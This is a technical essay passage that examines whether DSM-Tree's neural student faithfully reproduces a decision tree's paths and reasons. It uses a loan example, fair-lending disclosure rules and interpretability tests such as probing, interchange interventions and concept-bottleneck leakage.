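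After one wrong turn, the student's later turns no longer fit the nodes that the case reaches. The tree sends the applicant with income 38, savings 8 and debt 10 left and then right, to "grant". Suppose the student wrongly goes right at level 0 and then right again at level 1. The second turn matches the tree's, so it is correct according to the training loss. But the tree turned right at node A, which tests savings, while the student's path has reached node B, where turning right means a debt of 20 or more. The path therefore ends at "refuse", although node B's own test would have sent this applicant left, to "grant".

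This can happen because the student is given the level but not the node. A wrong turn can also lead into a branch longer than the tree's path for that case, and the student has had no training target for the extra levels.

A student that takes the wrong path can still give the tree's answer, because a tree usually has many more leaves than possible answers. If the student gets both turns wrong for the same applicant, it goes right and then left, which leads to another "grant" leaf in the loan tree. Suppose the student leaves the tree's path in 26% of cases. If it still reaches the tree's answer in half of them, as might happen with two classes, output fidelity is 87%. If it does so in only a tenth of them, as might happen with ten digits, output fidelity is 77%.

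Whether a wrong turn changes the answer also depends on where in the tree it happens. CART doesn't split a group whose members all have the same label, so if two leaves under the same node each contain a single class, they must give different answers, and a wrong turn at that node always changes the answer. A wrong turn higher up leads into a different branch, whose leaves may give any of the answers, so the answer may or may not change.

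Digits and Abalone show the largest losses, perhaps partly because they are the only datasets with more than two classes. They are also the two largest datasets, so their trees probably have more nodes for the student to copy.

The loss in accuracy also depends on how many cases leave the path:

accuracy lost = share of cases that leave the path × (teacher's accuracy on them − student's accuracy on them)

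On Abalone the student was 7.73 percentage points less accurate than the tree. Suppose that on the cases where the student left the tree's path, the tree was right 62% of the time, which is its overall accuracy, and the student was right a third of the time, as with random guessing among three classes. The student then left the path on about 27% of cases. Both accuracies are guesses, so the true share could be well above or below this.

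### Fidelity in other distilled models

Researchers who measure output fidelity often find it surprisingly low. Stanton and colleagues studied students with the same design as their teachers, so the students were capable of matching them. On MNIST, a small student network agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images once it had enough training examples. On CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, a student's agreement with a single teacher stayed below 80%. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best training recipe reached 86% agreement.

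Some of this agreement did not come from imitation. As a control, Stanton and colleagues used the same procedure to train students on a different teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own student did, since accurate models agree wherever they are both right. Measuring DSM-Tree's output fidelity would require a similar control, with a student trained on a second tree grown from another sample of the data. Path fidelity is harder to reach by accident, because accurate trees can give the same answers by different paths. There is no particular reason to expect the second tree's student to follow the first tree's paths.

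Stanton and colleagues traced the low agreement mainly to training, because students disagreed with their teachers even on the training examples. In one experiment, a 20-layer student matched its teacher on 79% of those examples after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. The researchers then started students from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's share was a quarter or less, the students still ended up far from the teacher. At 37.5%, agreement rose to nearly 100%. So weights that matched the teacher existed, but training from a random start did not reach them.

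This makes it less safe to assume, as DSM-Tree's convergence guarantee does, that training finds the best weights. But a tree grown on a small table may be much easier to imitate than a classifier of photographs, and DSM-Tree's student may match nearly all of the tree's turns on its training data. Measuring path fidelity on the training cases would show whether it does. Low fidelity there would mean that the network is too small or that training failed to find good weights. High fidelity there but low fidelity on new cases would point to a shortage of data.

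More recent experiments also show that accuracy and fidelity can vary independently. Yaşar (2026), in *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness*, distilled four pairs of image networks. Students agreed with their teachers about equally in all four, but only some gained accuracy. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that agreement and performance are only weakly linked, and that the link is negative on two sets of arithmetic problems. The link may be stronger when data are scarce, as they are for most of DSM-Tree's datasets. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), students trained on small datasets gained more from distillation when they agreed more with their teachers, though agreement never reached 100%.

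Copying a teacher more closely can also make a student less accurate. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (2026) describes how a tweet-classifying network was converted into a circuit of logical rules. A circuit fitted to all the training tweets was 66.4% accurate and agreed with the network on 72.0% of test tweets. A circuit fitted only to tweets that the network got right was more accurate, at 68.3%, but agreed with the network slightly less often, at 71.0%.

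*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026), a study of particle jets (sprays of particles from collisions), found that distillation brought students closer to their teachers' probabilities in all 30 pairs tested. On some jets it also pulled students towards the teachers' mistakes, although overall it removed many more mistakes than it added. DSM-Tree's loss likewise rewards the student as much for following the tree to a wrong answer as to a right one. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether its training succeeded, but it is the only evidence Ramachandran and Sra offer that the student copies the tree. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues more generally that retaining a teacher's score should not be the default evidence of successful distillation.

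### Other networks trained on trees

Other work has directly measured how often a student's outputs match those of a tree-based teacher. In *TabKD*, Pereira, Khadka and Lei (2026) trained small networks to imitate several kinds of model without using the original data. They divided each variable into ranges at the points where the teacher's predictions change. A generator then produced artificial cases that covered all pairs of ranges evenly and concentrated on cases where student and teacher disagreed. They tested four datasets with four kinds of teacher, including random forests and gradient-boosted trees. In 14 of the 16 combinations, their students agreed with the teacher more often than students trained by five competing methods did.

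The student tended to agree with the tree more when the artificial cases covered more of the pairs of ranges. DSM-Tree's student trains only on the original cases, which may leave out many of these pairs.

Small tables seem difficult for neural students in general. In *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data* (2026), students built from boosted trees kept 98.8% to 99.6% of their teachers' performance on 16 two-class health datasets, and neural students kept less.

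Reinders and Rosenhahn (2019), in *Neural Random Forest Imitation*, also trained networks on artificial cases, but they used the trees' thresholds to create them. To create an applicant who should get a loan, their method would start at the root of the loan tree and draw an income near 40. It would then choose a side at random, being more likely to pick the side where "grant" is more common, and draw a new income if the first was on the wrong side. If it chose left, it would draw savings near 5, but not below 5, at node A. For a forest, the method repeats this for several trees and uses the forest's answer as the label. Many of the resulting cases lie close to a threshold, where a small error by the student is most likely to change a turn.

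The networks matched or exceeded the forests' accuracy on all five image datasets. They were also far smaller than networks translated directly from the forests' nodes, with 0.1 million weights instead of 27.2 million on CIFAR-10. On half the classes of CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 33.6% to 41.0% when Reinders and Rosenhahn built each artificial case from a random subset of the forest's trees, which produced more cases on which the trees disagreed. DSM-Tree could use a similar generator to produce more training cases for deep nodes that few real cases reach.

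Reinders and Rosenhahn reason that a network will be as accurate as the forest if it computes the same function. Equal accuracy doesn't imply that the two compute the same function, though, and they don't report how often the networks and forests agree. The networks that were more accurate than their forests must have disagreed with them on some cases.

DeepGBM, which trains a network to predict the leaf a case reaches, comes closest to DSM-Tree's aim. Ke and colleagues compared gradient-boosted trees with the network distilled from them on seven datasets of 90,000 to 46 million cases. For the six classification tasks they used AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The network's AUC was higher on all six, by 0.001 to 0.021, with the largest gain in predicting flight delays (from 0.7605 to 0.7816). On the seventh task, predicting a number,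 the two models' errors were almost equal.

These gains are better supported than DSM-Tree's gain on Heart Disease, because the datasets are much larger and each figure is an average over five runs. But Ke and colleagues trained the network on the true labels as well as on the trees' leaves, so it could improve on the trees by departing from them. They don't report the path fidelity of a network trained on a single tree, meaning how often it predicts the leaf that the tree reaches.

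## Whether the test written at a node explains the network's turn

Ramachandran and Sra describe DSM-Tree as "preserving interpretable structure" when it turns a tree into a network. They don't explain why the result should be interpretable, but the argument is easy to reconstruct. The student outputs a path through the teacher tree, and a loan officer can read the test at each node on that path, so the tests explain the answer.

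Both premises hold if the answer comes from the leaf at the end of the path. But the conclusion also requires the student's turns to depend on the tests. In the tree, each turn is the result of a test. The student instead computes each turn from all the applicant's variables and about 77,000 weights, without evaluating any test. The root keeps the label "income below 40" regardless of how the student computes its turn there.

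### Wrong turns and false reasons

Suppose the student has learned the root's threshold as 37 instead of 40, but at level 1 gives every applicant the turn it was meant to learn. As in the earlier example, the applicant with income 38, savings 8 and debt 10 goes right at the root and right again at node B, reaching "refuse", because the second turn still depends on savings.

A loan officer who read the reasons off this path would make two false statements to the applicant, that their income is 40 or more and that their debt is 20 or more.

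| Income | Savings | Debt | Tree's answer | Student's answer | Conditions on the student's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 8 | 10 | grant | refuse | income 40 or more (false), debt 20 or more (false) |
| 38 | 3 | 10 | refuse | grant | income 40 or more (false), debt below 20 (true) |
| 38 | 8 | 25 | grant | refuse | income 40 or more (false), debt 20 or more (true) |
| 36 | 8 | 10 | grant | grant | income below 40 (true), savings 5 or more (true) |

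Between incomes of 37 and 40, this student refuses everyone with savings of 5 or more and grants a loan to everyone with less, which is the exact reverse of the tree's rule. Its decision in this range depends on savings and not on debt, even though no test on its path involves savings.

The student's path includes a false reason of this kind whenever it departs from the tree's path. Each applicant meets all the conditions of exactly one leaf, the one the tree would choose. If the student ends at any other leaf, the condition at its first wrong turn must be false for that applicant.

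On Abalone, the student must have left the tree's path on at least 7.7% of the test cases, so for at least that share its path contains a false statement about the shellfish. Because the student takes its answers from the tree's leaves, it can improve on the tree's answers only by leaving the tree's path. On Heart Disease, its path therefore includes a false statement about every patient whose diagnosis it corrected.

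Such errors are at least easy to catch. A program can check each condition on the path against the applicant's data and flag any that are false, though doing so means running the tree.

### Right turns for the wrong reason

That check doesn't help when the student takes the correct path by using a different variable. In the earlier example, where incomes below 40 and debts below 15 always go together in the bank's records, a student could use debt in place of income. If debt is below 15, it would turn left at the root and apply the savings test at level 1; otherwise it would turn right and apply the debt test. It would match the tree's path for every applicant in the records, and every condition on its paths would be true, but the income condition wouldn't explain the turn at the root.

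One can detect the substitution by holding the named variable fixed, varying all the others, and counting how often the turn changes. The count is zero for the tree by construction. The first four rows below show this test for the root, and the last row shows what happens when income is changed instead.

| Income | Savings | Debt | Tree's turn at level 0 | Student's turn at level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
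| 38 | 8 | 10 | left | left |
| 38 | 3 | 10 | left | left |
| 38 | 8 | 25 | left | right |
| 38 | 3 | 25 | left | right |
| 42 | 8 | 10 | right | left |

With income fixed at 38, the student changes its turn in two of the three variations. A student that always turned left would show no changes in this first part of the test, so the test must also move the named variable across its threshold, as in the last row, and check that the turn changes when it should.

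Below the root, the test has to hold fixed the variables that the path has already tested, because a change in income can properly move an applicant to another node. In general terms:

changed-turn rate at level j = share of pairs (x, x′) in which the student's turns at level j differ

Here x is a real case. Its partner x′ matches it on every variable that the tree tests on x's path down to level j, and takes its other values from a randomly chosen case. A path of fifteen turns may test nearly every variable and leave little to vary. The tested variables can then vary too, provided that x′ still gets the same result at every node on the path. A small network could process many thousands of such pairs in seconds, but Ramachandran and Sra report no such test.

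The substitution matters to anyone who acts on the stated reasons. The tree and the student both refuse a loan to an applicant with income 38, savings 3 and debt 10, on the path "income below 40, savings below 5". The tree supports the advice "raise your income to 40", since an applicant with income 40 and debt 10 goes right, then left, to "grant". The student would still refuse, because it turns left when the debt is below 15 and left again because of the savings. It would grant the loan if the applicant kept the income of 38 but raised the debt to 16, because it would then turn right at the first node and the debt would still be below the 20 required at the next.

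The other half of the advice, to raise savings to 5, works on both models, so the stated reasons aren't all wrong. But nothing on the path shows which ones to believe. Advice is also an especially hard use for such a student, because an applicant who changes one thing and leaves the rest alone can break the pattern in the records. A good score on test cases that all follow the pattern doesn't show that the student will handle that applicant correctly.

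*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) introduces tests much like this one for image models that predict named concepts such as "red fruit". It defines a concept's local region as the smallest set of inputs needed to predict it. For the root's turn, that region would be income alone. A model respects locality if changes outside the local region don't affect its prediction.

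They measure this in three ways, and the choice matters in the loan example. Their "locality leakage" score finds the worst change that any values outside the region can produce. It would detect the student's use of debt, but perhaps only through inputs that never occur, such as an income of 38 and a debt of 5,000. "Locality intervention" avoids this by comparing only real cases that share the same true concept value. In the bank's records, though, no two applicants on the same side of the income threshold are on opposite sides of the debt threshold of 15, so this score would miss the substitution. Masking is a compromise that replaces inputs belonging to another concept with a constant, and its result here would depend on that constant. Setting debt to 0 leaves our applicant's turn unchanged, while setting it to 25 reverses it.

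Raman and colleagues found that many concept-based models in practical use fail to respect locality, even when the data contain no misleading correlation. A bank therefore couldn't show that its student network respects locality just by showing that income and debt are unrelated in its records.

A correlated variable can be a good basis for prediction, as debt would be if it identified low incomes without error. Raman and colleagues accept that such a predictor may be accurate, but argue that its output no longer shows what the model responded to, and that it is less robust when the other inputs change. That seems right, though how much it matters depends on the use. The label "income below 40" is good enough for forecasting which way the student will turn on applicants like the old ones, but not for advising applicants or telling them why the bank refused.

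An easy remedy may be to train the student on shuffled records as well, with labels from the teacher. Shuffling each column separately breaks the link between income and debt, so using debt in place of income would raise the student's loss. It is not known whether this would bring the changed-turn rate close to zero in a deep tree.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Raman and colleagues' tests of concept bottleneck models are the closest thing to a test of DSM-Tree's argument on other systems. These models, which Koh and colleagues described in 2020, first predict a list of concepts from an image and then predict the final label from those concepts alone. A model might answer "cherry" because it found "red fruit" and "circular fruit". Like DSM-Tree's turns, the concepts are named intermediate outputs that are supposed to explain the answer.

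Margeloiu et al. (2021) and Mahinpei et al. (2021) reported that the concepts often encode more information than their names indicate, a problem known as leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces leakage to soft labels, which give the second stage a probability for each concept instead of a yes or no. For example, a model's "low income" concept might come out at 0.91 for poor applicants with savings and 0.97 for poor applicants without. Both values mean "low income", but the second stage can learn to grant at 0.91 and refuse at 0.97. The explanation "refused because of low income" would then leave out the role of savings.

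How the two stages are trained matters. In joint training, errors in the final label also change the concepts. In sequential training, the second stage learns from the first stage's predictions, and in independent training it learns from the true concepts. DSM-Tree is closest to independent training. Its student learns the turns without seeing the answers, the leaf answers come from the teacher, and only "left" or "right" passes from one level to the next, so probabilities of 0.91 and 0.97 lead to the same child node.

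This closes the main route for leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a variant with the same safeguard, which rounds each concept to yes or no before predicting the label. The protection isn't complete, since *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that leakage also occurs with binary concepts, though more weakly. The protection would be lost if DSM-Tree took its answers from the undefined classifier in Algorithm 6 and that classifier read the applicant's variables directly. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls such a direct route a bypass. Despite its title, that paper accepts that accurate concept predictions don't guarantee an effective bottleneck.

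The argument for transparency would fail even without leakage. Leakage concerns what a concept's value conveys to the next stage beyond the concept itself, while locality concerns which inputs produced the value. The network's turn can convey nothing except "left" and still be computed from debt when the node's test doesn't mention debt.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested for leakage by retraining models after giving each image the concept labels of another, randomly chosen image. The shuffled labels contain no information about the right answer, so a retrained model that still predicts well must be passing that information along some other way. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, while an older design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its second stage read class information from continuous concept values. DSM-Tree would very probably pass a version of this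 test with shuffled turns, since its student never trains on the answers. But a student that used debt in place of income would pass just as well, so the test can't show whether the network uses the feature written at the node.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) shows even more clearly that a good score can mislead. It measures leakage as how much more information a predicted concept carries about the label than the true concept does, so zero means no leakage. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.0523, and the leakiest of the four designs, ProbCBM, scored 0.1084. ECBM had the best score, 0.0017, but only because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, which therefore don't explain its predictions. These figures come from a single training run, but the reason for ECBM's low score doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

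### Names given after training

One advantage of DSM-Tree over these image models is that its labels are exact. "Income below 40" is true or false of an applicant, but someone has to judge whether a picture contains something red. The contrast is sharpest with Neural-Backed Decision Trees, image classifiers whose nodes are labeled only after the network has learned its classes.

*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) replaces the last layer of a trained image network with a tree. That layer has one list of weights for each class. The method groups classes with similar weights into pairs, then pairs those groups, and so on up to a root. Each inner node gets the average of the weights below it. At each node, the child whose weights better match the image's features gets the higher probability, and the tree predicts the class with the highest product of probabilities along its path. Further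 training with an added loss improved these decisions. Each node is named after the closest category shared by the classes below it in WordNet, a hierarchy of nouns, so a node above "dog" and "cat" becomes "mammal".

With a strong network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the tree was almost as accurate as the original network (97.55% against 97.62%). But the nodes' names play no part in training, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a node may divide images by something else, such as whether the scene is underwater or on land. They treat each name as a hypothesis and test it by running the node on images of classes that the network never saw in training, then counting how many go to the child that the name predicts. An elephant, for example, should go to "animal" at a node named "animal or vehicle".

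For the root of the 97.55% model, the name predicted the turn for 80% to 95% of images from unseen classes. A weaker network did less well on images from another collection:

| Name of the node | Unseen classes | Sent to the predicted side | Original network, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal or vehicle | 71 | 74.79% | 66.08% |
| placental or vertebrate | 36 | 54.89% | 45.50% |
| carnivore or ungulate | 19 | 67.78% | 51.37% |
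| motor vehicle or craft | 9 | 77.78% | 69.33% |

Wan and colleagues emphasise that the tree beats the original network in every row, but the absolute figures matter more for judging whether the names explain the turns. At a node with two children, 54.89% isn't much better than chance, and the name "placental or vertebrate" was hardly usable to begin with, since placental mammals are vertebrates.

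Results for individual classes show that a node may respond to something other than the test written at it. The tree sent 88% of seashore pictures, which contain no vehicle, to vehicles with blue surroundings, mostly "ship". Wan and colleagues concluded that the model relies on context, here the water. The tree also classed 90% of teddy bears as animals, most often dogs. Wan and colleagues took this as evidence that the idea of an animal generalises to stuffed ones, but a node that responded to fur and brown colouring would give the same result.

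People seem to find such paths convincing whether or not they should. In one survey, Wan and colleagues showed people three images and asked which one the model had got wrong. When shown the tree's path without its last step, people picked correctly in 237 of 600 responses, compared with 87 for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected a prediction. Random guessing would give about 200. Wan and colleagues point out that participants couldn't have spotted the roughly 37% of the tree's errors that happen at the last step. Spotting all the others would still have given about 378 correct responses.

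In another survey, people classified badly blurred images with help from both models. Each model was right on 30% of the images, yet 52% of the responses agreed with the tree and 28% with the original network. When people were asked directly which explanation they trusted, 65.9% of those with a preference chose the tree's, and the share rose to 73.5% for images the models had got wrong. The extra trust didn't come with extra accuracy, so it looks more like a reason for caution than the gain Wan and colleagues consider it.

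Their four-step test is nevertheless a good model for DSM-Tree, where it would be much easier to run. The hypothesis is already written on the node, and a program can generate applicants with any combination of income, savings and debt, so there is no need to collect photographs. If a student passed the test on a wide range of such applicants, its labels would be justified. The student might still compute the turns differently from the tree, and only tests on its hidden units could show whether it does.

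### Reasons for refusing credit

For loans, US law gives a usable answer to how faithful an explanation needs to be. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains that citing internal policy or a failure to reach the qualifying score isn't enough, so telling applicants only which leaf the model sent them to wouldn't be enough either.

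Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives for a refusal must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. If a standard form doesn't list the factor actually used, ticking the closest one doesn't satisfy the rule, according to an appendix to the regulation, which BankersOnline reproduces.

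These requirements remain in force after two years of regulatory changes. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on credit refusals by complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the circular was only guidance on the rule, which did not change. The amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026, set out in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), concern policies with unintended discriminatory effects, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. In October, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a lawsuit over those three changes. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a separate rule from May 2026 ended the collection of refusal reasons in official data on small-business lending, but applicants still have the right to hear the reasons.

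The student that uses debt in place of income would fail this standard. It refuses the applicant with income 38, savings 3 and debt 10, but the tests on its path are of income and savings. The notice therefore omits debt, which was a principal reason for the refusal. The commentary forbids that omission, though a bank might argue that it did "consider" income because income was among the network's inputs. Naming income here is much like choosing the closest item on the form.

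The bank could still use the student lawfully if it found the reasons another way. The commentary doesn't prescribe one method, but it suggests, for instance, naming the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average. The bank might work out something similar by varying each input and seeing how the student's answer changes. The notice would then rest on that analysis and make no use of the readable path.

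The commentary also lets a lender name a factor without saying how it counted against the applicant. A notice may list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. This makes false reasons harder to spot. If the student with the misplaced threshold refuses our original applicant and the notice lists only "debt", the applicant cannot tell that the path put their debt at 20 or more. An accurate notice would have to list savings, because the lender must disclose the actual reason even when its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. But the applicant would naturally conclude that savings of 8 were too low and save more, and the student would refuse them again.

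## Whether the network computes its answer the way the tree does

Varying an applicant's income or debt shows which inputs affect the student's turns, but finding out how the student computes them requires examining its hidden units.

### What running the tree would require

The tree runs one test at a time and skips every test not on the applicant's path. A network that did the same would need an internal state that represents the result of the income test and determines which test comes next.

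DSM-Tree's student can't literally compute its answer the way the tree does. It runs once for each level, and nothing carries over from one run to the next, so running the levels in reverse order would give the same turns. Each run passes through only two hidden layers, too few for fifteen comparisons in a row. The student also does the same arithmetic for every applicant, while the tree's comparisons depend on the applicant's path.

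A looser standard makes more sense for such a network. The student could compute the node tests in parallel, keep each result in a separate internal state, and combine the results as the tree would, like the earlier network that computed I × S + (1 − I) × D from the results of the income, savings and debt tests. The tree would then accurately show the student's parts and how they connect, but not the order in which the student runs the tests.

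The training doesn't require even this much. The student might instead have two detectors, one for low income with high savings and one for high income with high debt, and turn right at level 1 when either is active. Or it might first work out which leaf the applicant belongs to, which the tree does last, and then use the leaf to find the turn for the current level. Both designs give the correct turn for every applicant. Some networks, such as those in *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees* (2024), have a unit for each node test by design, but the units in an ordinary hidden layer aren't assigned to particular tests.

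### Reading and copying hidden activity

Probing is the simplest way to search for a node test inside a network. A probe is a small model that predicts a chosen fact from the network's hidden activity, usually with a weighted sum. To look for the income test, one would run several thousand applicants through the student, record the 256 numbers that each applicant produces in one hidden layer, and fit a probe to predict from them whether income is below 40. If the probe predicts accurately for new applicants, the layer contains that information.

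This is weak evidence on its own. Income is one of the student's inputs, so the first hidden layer would carry much information about it even with random weights. A fair test would compare the trained student with an untrained copy and concentrate on incomes near 40, where the probe should do much better on a network that had learned the threshold. The test would also need applicants whose income and debt vary separately, or the probe might succeed by using debt instead. A more basic limit, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, is that a network need not use the information a probe finds in it.

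An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses an intermediate result to compute its answer. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, copies part of the hidden activity from the source run into the base run, and lets the base run finish. If the copied activity represents the result of the income test, the network's output should change exactly as the tree's would if only that result changed.

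Here is an interchange for the turn at level 1:

| Run | Income test | Savings test | Debt test | Turn at level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: income 38, savings 8, debt 10 | below 40 | 5 or more | below 20 | right |
| Source: income 55, savings 3, debt 30 | 40 or more | below 5 | 20 or more | right |
| Base with the source's income result | 40 or more | 5 or more | below 20 | left (predicted) |

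With the income result swapped, the tree would continue at node B, where the base applicant's debt of 10 leads left. The pair makes a good test because both applicants' second turn is right without the swap, so a network can't produce the predicted "left" by keeping the base applicant's turn or copying the source's. The final answer would be less informative, since "right, left" leads to "grant", which the base applicant gets anyway.

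The student with two detectors fails such tests. Suppose they are the only units in its second hidden layer. The base applicant activates the detector for low income with high savings, and the source applicant activates the detector for high income with high debt. Copying the second detector's value from the source, or both values, leaves at least one detector active, so the student still turns right. Copying only the first value leaves both detectors off, and the student turns left, as the tree predicts. But if the base applicant's debt is 30, the tree predicts right, and the same copy still gives left. No choice of units in this layer passes both tests, although the student takes the correct turn for every applicant. The previous layer might still contain a separate income state, so the result depends on which layer is tested.

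Geiger and colleagues call the share of interchanges that come out as predicted the interchange intervention accuracy. Their smallest example is a network that computes whether two inputs a and b, each 0 or 1, are both 1. Its hidden units are

h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b  h₂ = 0.05a + 0.5b

and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. The total is 1.05 when both inputs are 1 and at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is always right. Now take h₁ from the input (1, 0) and put it into the run for (0, 1). If h₁ stood for a and h₂ for b, the network would now have two 1s and should output "true". The total is only 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so it outputs "false". Each unit contains a trace of the other input, and the correct answer depends on those traces. Of the 32 possible interchanges, 26 come out as predicted, or 81.25%.

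Ramachandran and Sra report no probes or interchanges on DSM-Tree's student, and nobody else seems to have published any. They do examine what a diffusion model learned from artificial clusters of points, and recover a hierarchy from the times at which the clusters merge. Similar tests on the student would be easy to run, because it is a small network and the predicted turn for any interchange can be read from the teacher.

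### A correct path found backwards

In the closest experiment on another system, a network learned to output correct paths through trees but computed them in the opposite direction, from the goal back to the root. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a small six-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 150,000 random 16-node trees. Given a shuffled list of a tree's connections, its root and a goal leaf, the transformer had to list in order the nodes on the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

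The network starts at the goal and climbs toward the root, although its output suggests that it starts at the root and picks a branch at each node. The first layer records each node's parent at that node's position. Probes for the complete parent-child connection, read at the child's position, had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.11 before this layer and 1.00 after it. The first layer also copies the goal to the position where the network predicts its next output. Each later layer looks up the parent of the node reached so far, so the network can climb up to five levels in one pass.

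Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by swapping activity between trees. If a layer supplies the node at a certain height above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between two trees with the same node at that height. After such swaps, the network kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five steps. On longer paths, it also climbs from other nodes in parallel, stores the partial paths at spare positions and joins them up. Replacing the stored partial paths had no effect for paths of up to four steps, very little at five and a clear effect beyond that. When these methods aren't enough, the network falls back on a rule of thumb and favours child nodes that aren't leaves.

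Working backwards is sensible here because, as *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) explains, a node has only one parent but may have several children, so only the path up from the goal is fixed. DSM-Tree's student can't use this strategy because its input doesn't include a goal. But a student that identified the leaf first and then worked out the turns from it would be doing something similar, and its output would look just as orderly.

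### Training on an algorithm's steps

The turns in DSM-Tree's training data resemble the "hints" used in neural algorithmic reasoning, a field that trains networks to carry out classic algorithms such as sorting. According to *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026), hints describe the algorithm's intermediate states, and training commonly penalises errors in both the hints and the final output. *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) notes that without hints, all sorting algorithms become indistinguishable. Trees that give the same answers are also indistinguishable without their turns, which is why DSM-Tree includes them.

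These networks apply the same block of units repeatedly, and the hints predicted at one step usually feed into the next, so a later step can depend on an earlier one. DSM-Tree's student lacks this advantage because it predicts each turn separately. If hints often fail to produce the intended algorithm even in these networks, the student's separate predictions are unlikely to do better.

Evidence is mixed on whether training a network on an algorithm's steps makes it compute its answer that way. *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks* (2022) compared training with and without these steps, called hints, on a benchmark of textbook algorithms. Hints mostly lowered accuracy on inputs unlike the training data. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (2023) examined networks that had learned to sort. The one trained on the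 steps of insertion sort, which places items one by one, kept some of that sequential order, but its intermediate predictions were poorly connected to its final output. The one trained without hints settled almost all of its output in the first few steps, mostly in parallel. The hints therefore affected how the network worked but didn't firmly tie its answer to the steps.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, obtained far better results by combining hints with a restricted design. Their network works on a graph. After every step it must put each node and connection into one of a small, fixed set of states, and each node receives a message from exactly one neighbour. Numbers such as distances stay separate from the states and affect only the choice of neighbour. The training graphs had at most 16 nodes and the largest test graphs had 1,600. On those,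 the network compared as follows with the stronger of two unrestricted ones:

| Task | Unrestricted: nodes correct | Unrestricted: whole graphs correct | Discrete: both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 98.5% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Depth-first search | 23.1% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Shortest paths | 84.5% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Minimum spanning tree | 66.8% | 0.0% | 100% |

The breadth-first row shows how small error rates add up over 1,600 nodes, as they do over the turns of a path.

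Both the discrete states and the hints mattered. Without the discrete states, the network did no better than the unrestricted networks on any task. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova tested the discrete network without hints only on breadth-first search, where it never reached a perfect score. It used its states to number the layers of nodes around the starting point, and it made errors once it ran out of states.

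A finite set of states also allows a stronger check than probing. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova confirmed that each possible state change in their trained networks matched the algorithm, so they could guarantee correct execution on graphs of any size. But the restrictions limit what the network can compute in one step, and training isn't guaranteed to find a correct solution.

If each run of DSM-Tree's student likewise received the current node as a discrete state from the previous run, the student would at least have to follow the tree's order, and one could check its comparison at each node separately.

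### Recovering a tree from hidden activity

A network might contain the tree's intermediate results even if nobody trained it to. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, proves that an algorithm can efficiently extract the tree from such a network if the network stores these results in a simple form.

The theorem concerns trees whose inputs are yes-or-no facts, like I, S and D. Each path from the root, including paths that stop before a leaf, corresponds to a conjunction of conditions. The loan tree has seven: one for the empty path, which is always true, two after the first turn ("income below 40" and "income 40 or more"), and four at the leaves, such as "income below 40 and savings below 5". Let φ(x) be the list of all the hidden units' activities for input x. The condition is that every path p has a list of weights w such that

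w · φ(x) = 1 if x meets all the conditions on p, and 0 otherwise

where the length of w is at most some number τ. In other words, a linear probe without very large weights can read every conjunction exactly. This is a version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode meaningful features as weighted sums of activity.

The extraction has two phases. The first is a search that starts with the empty path and adds one condition at a time. After each addition, a probe tests whether the network encodes the new conjunction, and the algorithm extends only the conjunctions that pass. In the loan case, it would keep "income below 40" and go on to test "income below 40 and savings below 5". The second phase joins the conjunctions that passed into the tree that agrees most often with the network.

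The limit on the weights keeps the search small. Boix-Adserà proves that, for uniformly random inputs, the number of conjunctions of k conditions that a network can encode in this way is at most

2^(3k+4) × τ² × average of ‖φ(x)‖²

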